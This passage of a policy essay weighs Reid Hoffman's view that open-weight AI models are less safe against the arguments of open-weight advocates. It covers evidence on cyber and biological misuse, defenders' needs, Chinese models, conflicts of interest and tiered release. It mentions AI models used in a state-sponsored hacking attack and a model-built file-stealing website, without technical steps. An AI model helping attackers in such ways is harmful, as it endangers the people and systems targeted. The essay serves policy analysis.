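This incident is better evidence about open weights than the French case, because the defenders reported using an open model. The claim that the attackers in the French case used one comes from an outsider who said he had no inside information. But a single break-in can't show whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers overall. Companies have good reason to publicize a successful defense, while hackers rarely announce which model they used.

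### Rogue states, criminals and terrorists

Most of the evidence from incidents concerns states, and it shows that government hackers want AI and will use whatever they can get, including hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI in a largely automated attack on technology companies and government agencies. Fortune (2026) cited the case in March and reported experts as saying there was no public evidence that Iran could yet run AI agents at that level. Anthropic could investigate the attack because it controlled the model the hackers were using. This supports Hoffman's preference for hosted access, although monitoring did not prevent the attack.

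States also have trained hackers and money, so a free model may help them less than it would help a small gang. OpenAI imagined an attacker with expertise and a seven-figure budget, which could be a state or a rich criminal group. The test results are therefore most relevant to those two, and a poor amateur would probably get less out of the same weights.

The evidence on ordinary criminals is harder to interpret. Recorded Future counted nearly 3,000 servers running an open-source hacking agent, a program that directs a model through a break-in largely on its own. The number had doubled in a month. But the agent is open-source software, not an open-weight model, and the count does not show who runs the servers or whether anyone has used them to break into anything.

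Apart from tests, there is little evidence about how much models could help terrorists, especially with biological attacks. The tests so far measure a model's knowledge, and a high score on laboratory questions does not mean that a novice could use the model to grow a pathogen. To measure how much a model helps, researchers would have to give novices harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results.

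Researchers can test cyberattacks much more realistically, because they can stage a whole attack in a simulated network. Real attacks are also frequent and leave traces to study. But keeping hacking knowledge out of a model would be harder. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early. Developers are working to fix those weaknesses anyway, because they also make a model worse at ordinary programming. A model trained on no code would be safer, but few people would want it.

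Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns, as O'Brien and colleagues showed on a small scale. An attacker also has to obtain materials and do physical work, which takes time and can go wrong. But researchers can't stage a biological attack to test a model, so a developer deciding whether to publish its weights has to rely on indirect tests.

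## What defenders of open weights answer

### Who has argued with Hoffman

Hoffman has rarely argued about open weights with the people who defend them. The closest he came was in a June 2024 Forbes article on Silicon Valley's rival camps. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley told the magazine he believed fast-improving open models had spooked Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hoffman replied that Gurley could have joined him during his 11 years on Mozilla's board, and told him not to be the "Johnny-come-lately Mr. Open Source". They questioned each other's motives through a reporter, and neither discussed what a terrorist could do with a retrained model.

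Hoffman said of Marc Andreessen, "I'm much more nuanced on open source than he is." Andreessen declined an interview. He had argued with Vinod Khosla about open source on X that March. Fortune (2024) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined in.

A better opportunity came on 30 August 2024, with the All-In podcast episode *In conversation with Reid Hoffman & Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2024). One of the hosts was Hoffman's former PayPal colleague David Sacks, who later became the White House's AI and crypto czar. According to TubeGraph's automated summary, Hoffman repeated that OpenAI had promised open access, not open source, and predicted "winners all over the place" among open and proprietary models. Neither that summary nor Video Highlight's *In conversation with Reid Hoffman & Robert F. Kennedy Jr* includes an argument about misuse, though automated summaries can miss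 things.

Sacks and Hoffman quarreled over Anthropic in October 2025. Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to get rules that would hold back its rivals. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Neither man mentioned open weights in the exchange as reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

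Hoffman has also signed statements alongside his supposed opponents. In July 2023, about ten weeks after he told Cowen that open source was "less safe", he signed a statement supporting Meta's release of the open-weight model Llama 2. Meta (2023) also lists Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, as a signatory, and Fortune (2023) reports that Andreessen signed too. The signatories said that open innovation "gives us all a stake in the AI development process" (OpenUK, 2023). Meta's title for the statement referred to "today's AI", so Hoffman could sign it and still object to publishing a more powerful model later.

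Hoffman does not seem to have debated Andreessen, LeCun or Clement Delangue in public. Their positions conflict with his, but most of his replies to their arguments have to come from what he has said to other people.

### How much danger a release adds

LeCun told Forbes in 2024 that there was "no safety issue" and that the technology of the time posed no existential risk. In the same article, Hoffman worried that someone could train a freely available model to help create a bioweapon that would kill 100 million people, and he stressed that no one could undo a model's release. The two were partly addressing different risks, since an attack that killed 100 million people would not end humanity. LeCun could have been right about existential risk while Hoffman still had good reason to worry.

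The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the marginal risk and be ready to act if that risk grew. That advice still makes sense, but the models it was based on are long out of date. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and again decided against one.

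Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has since made a testable version of the marginal-risk argument. In the early fall of 2026, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he judged to be at the same level. More than a month after its developer published the weights, he saw little public sign of change. He did expect a leak of Mythos to cause more security incidents, by speeding up existing trends.

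"Black October" then brought a run of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software, including GitLab. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He now expected a costly period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for this. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability, but still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

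Lambert also discussed an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which he took as a reminder that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

Black October doesn't settle the matter, because people often disclose flaws so that others can fix them. A rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are working faster, that attackers soon will be, or both. Lambert's prediction about hacking has been fairly accurate so far.

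But his argument does not cover biology, where even a very small probability could be a large risk. If publishing a model had one chance in 100,000 of leading to the attack Hoffman described, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. Nobody knows the real probability, and neither LeCun's reassurance about the models of 2024 nor the tests of gpt-oss are enough to estimate it.

### What defenders need

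Hugging Face made its case for open defense in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published in April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Hugging Face attributes Mythos's success at finding flaws to the whole system around the model, including computing power and the software that directs the model. A smaller model inside a well-designed system might therefore do similar work more cheaply.

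Hugging Face divides security work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and getting the fix to users. A single vendor has to do all of this for closed software, while an open project can share the work among many people. The company also argues that keeping code secret protects it less than it used to, because AI can increasingly work out what a compiled program does. Much of the software inside old equipment is closed and no longer maintained.

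Its most practical point is that a bank investigating a break-in may not want to send its internal records to an outside AI company. With an open-weight model, the bank can analyze them on its own machines, fine-tune the model on its own data and require a person to approve each risky step.

The break-in at Hugging Face three months later gave the argument a real example. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open defensive tools.

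Hoffman would presumably reply that companies can relax their models' refusals for trusted defenders without publishing the weights. This would have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem, but not the bank's. A developer could license a private copy of the weights to the bank, at some risk of a leak. Small companies and volunteers who maintain free software would probably be the last to get such a license.

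Attackers can also build the cheap systems that Hugging Face points to. Better detection does little for organizations that don't install fixes. Most of the exposed French refrigeration systems ran software with flaws that were already public. Defenders have a strong claim to capable models that they can run privately, but that doesn't mean everyone else should have the same models on the same day.

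### Who controls the models

Andreessen's main objection to limits on open models is about power. In a post quoted by Forbes, he claimed that big technology companies and the AI developers they fund want a "government-protected cartel". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, makes a less combative version of the argument. He describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released all of it. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," he writes.

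At the Council on Foreign Relations, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy cited to Hoffman the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power unless political institutions prevent it. Hoffman replied that concentrated power was older than industry, and that companies building for billions of people tend to give everyone the same product. He said Apple's chief executive uses the same iPhone as an Uber driver. He also proposed that auditors check AI companies' work and make the results available to government, as they do with corporate accounts, according to the transcript. On All-In, he dismissed the idea of a single "God model" and said he expected companies to combine many models, large and small.

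The iPhone comparison is a good answer to the worry that only the rich will get good AI. It is a much weaker answer to worries about control, since Apple decides which apps every iPhone owner can install. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even though they had been using the same model as Americans. A company in Toronto with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. Auditors would not have prevented the cutoff, because Anthropic was obeying the government.

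Hoffman could answer that people can protect themselves from a cutoff with a model that is good but not the best. The Māori speech models and the phone app for cassava farmers are not the kind of AI he worries about. But he also told el Kaliouby that a model 85 percent as good is worth almost nothing when the work is valuable enough. If he is right, a firm doing that work depends on a few American companies, and an older open-weight model would be a poor substitute. Krikorian's argument therefore justifies a good supply of open models. Whether it justifies publishing the very best ones depends on how much independence is worth compared with the risk of misuse, and Hoffman has never said how he would compare them.

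### Chinese models and the July 2026 letter

The drawbacks of American restraint seem greatest when Chinese developers are giving their models away. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3 appeared. Newcomer reports that when the Trump administration considered banning top Chinese models that July, more than 200 startups and investors formed a group to oppose the ban.

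Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's response, according to Fortune (2026). In the letter Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that America will lead in AI only if open models spread into factories, hospitals and farms. They ask policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared data sets and testing tools;
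- avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas;
- leave distillation legal, which means training one model on another's output, and deal with unlawful copying separately.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but do not name a capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish.

The first version of the letter lists 25 organizations, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic or Greylock. Only organizations signed, so neither Microsoft's signature nor the absence of Hoffman's name shows what Hoffman, a Microsoft director, thinks. He doesn't appear to have commented on the letter.

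Andreessen made a more pessimistic version of the argument in 2024. He assumed that Chinese agents were already downloading the leading American companies' work every night, so keeping the weights private would achieve little. Khosla replied that restricting access could at least keep China behind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that rivals' ability to build weapons was no reason to leave "the keys in the ignition of a tank". Even if Andreessen was right about spying, publication would still give the weights to criminals and terrorists who lack China's ability to steal them.

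Hoffman wants American technology to set the world's standard, so he can't easily dismiss the argument about China. But that argument supports only some releases. Once Moonshot has published a model, an American company that publishes one no more capable adds little risk and gives customers an alternative. Publishing a model six months ahead of Moonshot's, however, would give everyone, including Moonshot, abilities that nobody could previously download. The letter's signatories don't make this distinction.

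### Who gains from limits

Martin Casado, Andreessen's colleague, told Forbes that companies in the lead call AI dangerous in order to keep it closed. If a law made open models expensive to release, some customers who would have switched to Kimi would keep paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and Hoffman's investments would be worth more.

But defenders of open weights have investments too. Andreessen sat on Meta's board while the company was releasing Llama. His firm led a funding round of more than $400 million for Mistral and reportedly bought shares in OpenAI. In *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, Meyer (2023) treated both Hoffman and Andreessen as directors with conflicts of interest.

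Support for the July letter did not split neatly between closed and open companies. Microsoft rents out computing power and can earn money when customers run open models on it. Nvidia sells chips for both open and closed models. OpenAI signed even though Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had just warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", as Krywko reports. Signing did not commit OpenAI to publishing anything. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) asked whether the companies' support was genuine, and the researcher Yoav Artzi called the debate extremely opportunistic in his *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026).

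Hoffman's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims against other evidence, and Casado's claims need the same checking. But Hoffman's interest doesn't make his claims wrong, and his support for Llama 2 and for small open models is hard to explain if he only wants to protect his investments.

### Between a ban and unrestricted release

Few people in this dispute want to outlaw open weights. Dario Amodei, who wants the government to test both open and closed models, said in July 2026 that he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. He wrote that any extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* proposes a group of American open-weight developers working under a framework for reducing risk. The Astral Codex Ten blogger, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is neutral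 on open weights and would not spend political effort on a ban now. He thinks the closed developers' lead of about six months would give them time to warn everyone else of a danger.

A company could combine these ideas by releasing models in tiers. Suppose it finishes a model in January and tests a copy that its staff have retrained for harm. If the copy can do no more than models already online, the company publishes the weights at once. If the copy is much better at finding software flaws, the company gives defenders hosted access first and publishes the weights in July, so they have six months to fix the flaws. If the copy could help a novice make a pathogen, the company keeps the weights private, because six months is not enough time to protect everyone against it.

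This is close to what Hoffman has asked for. He told Forbes that society should first deal with urgent dangers that could affect millions of people, and that for other things "you can put the genie back in the bottle". At the Council on Foreign Relations he wanted to be "evaluative" about each release, and his proposal for auditors would let someone outside the company check the tests. He would probably start out more suspicious of open models than Amodei's wording allows, since he has already called them less safe as a class. He has not endorsed a particular system of tiers.

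A license is a weaker compromise. Meta released Llama 2 with an acceptable use policy and required companies with more than 700 million users to get a separate commercial license. Such terms can restrain a large company that Meta could sue, but a terrorist would ignore them.

Tiers also have a timing problem. If American companies always wait until a Chinese model has matched theirs, their open models will never be the best available, which is what the July signatories fear. If they don't wait, defenders lose the six months. The US government could require American developers to have their models tested and could bar American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model that failed the tests, but it could not stop people elsewhere from downloading that model.
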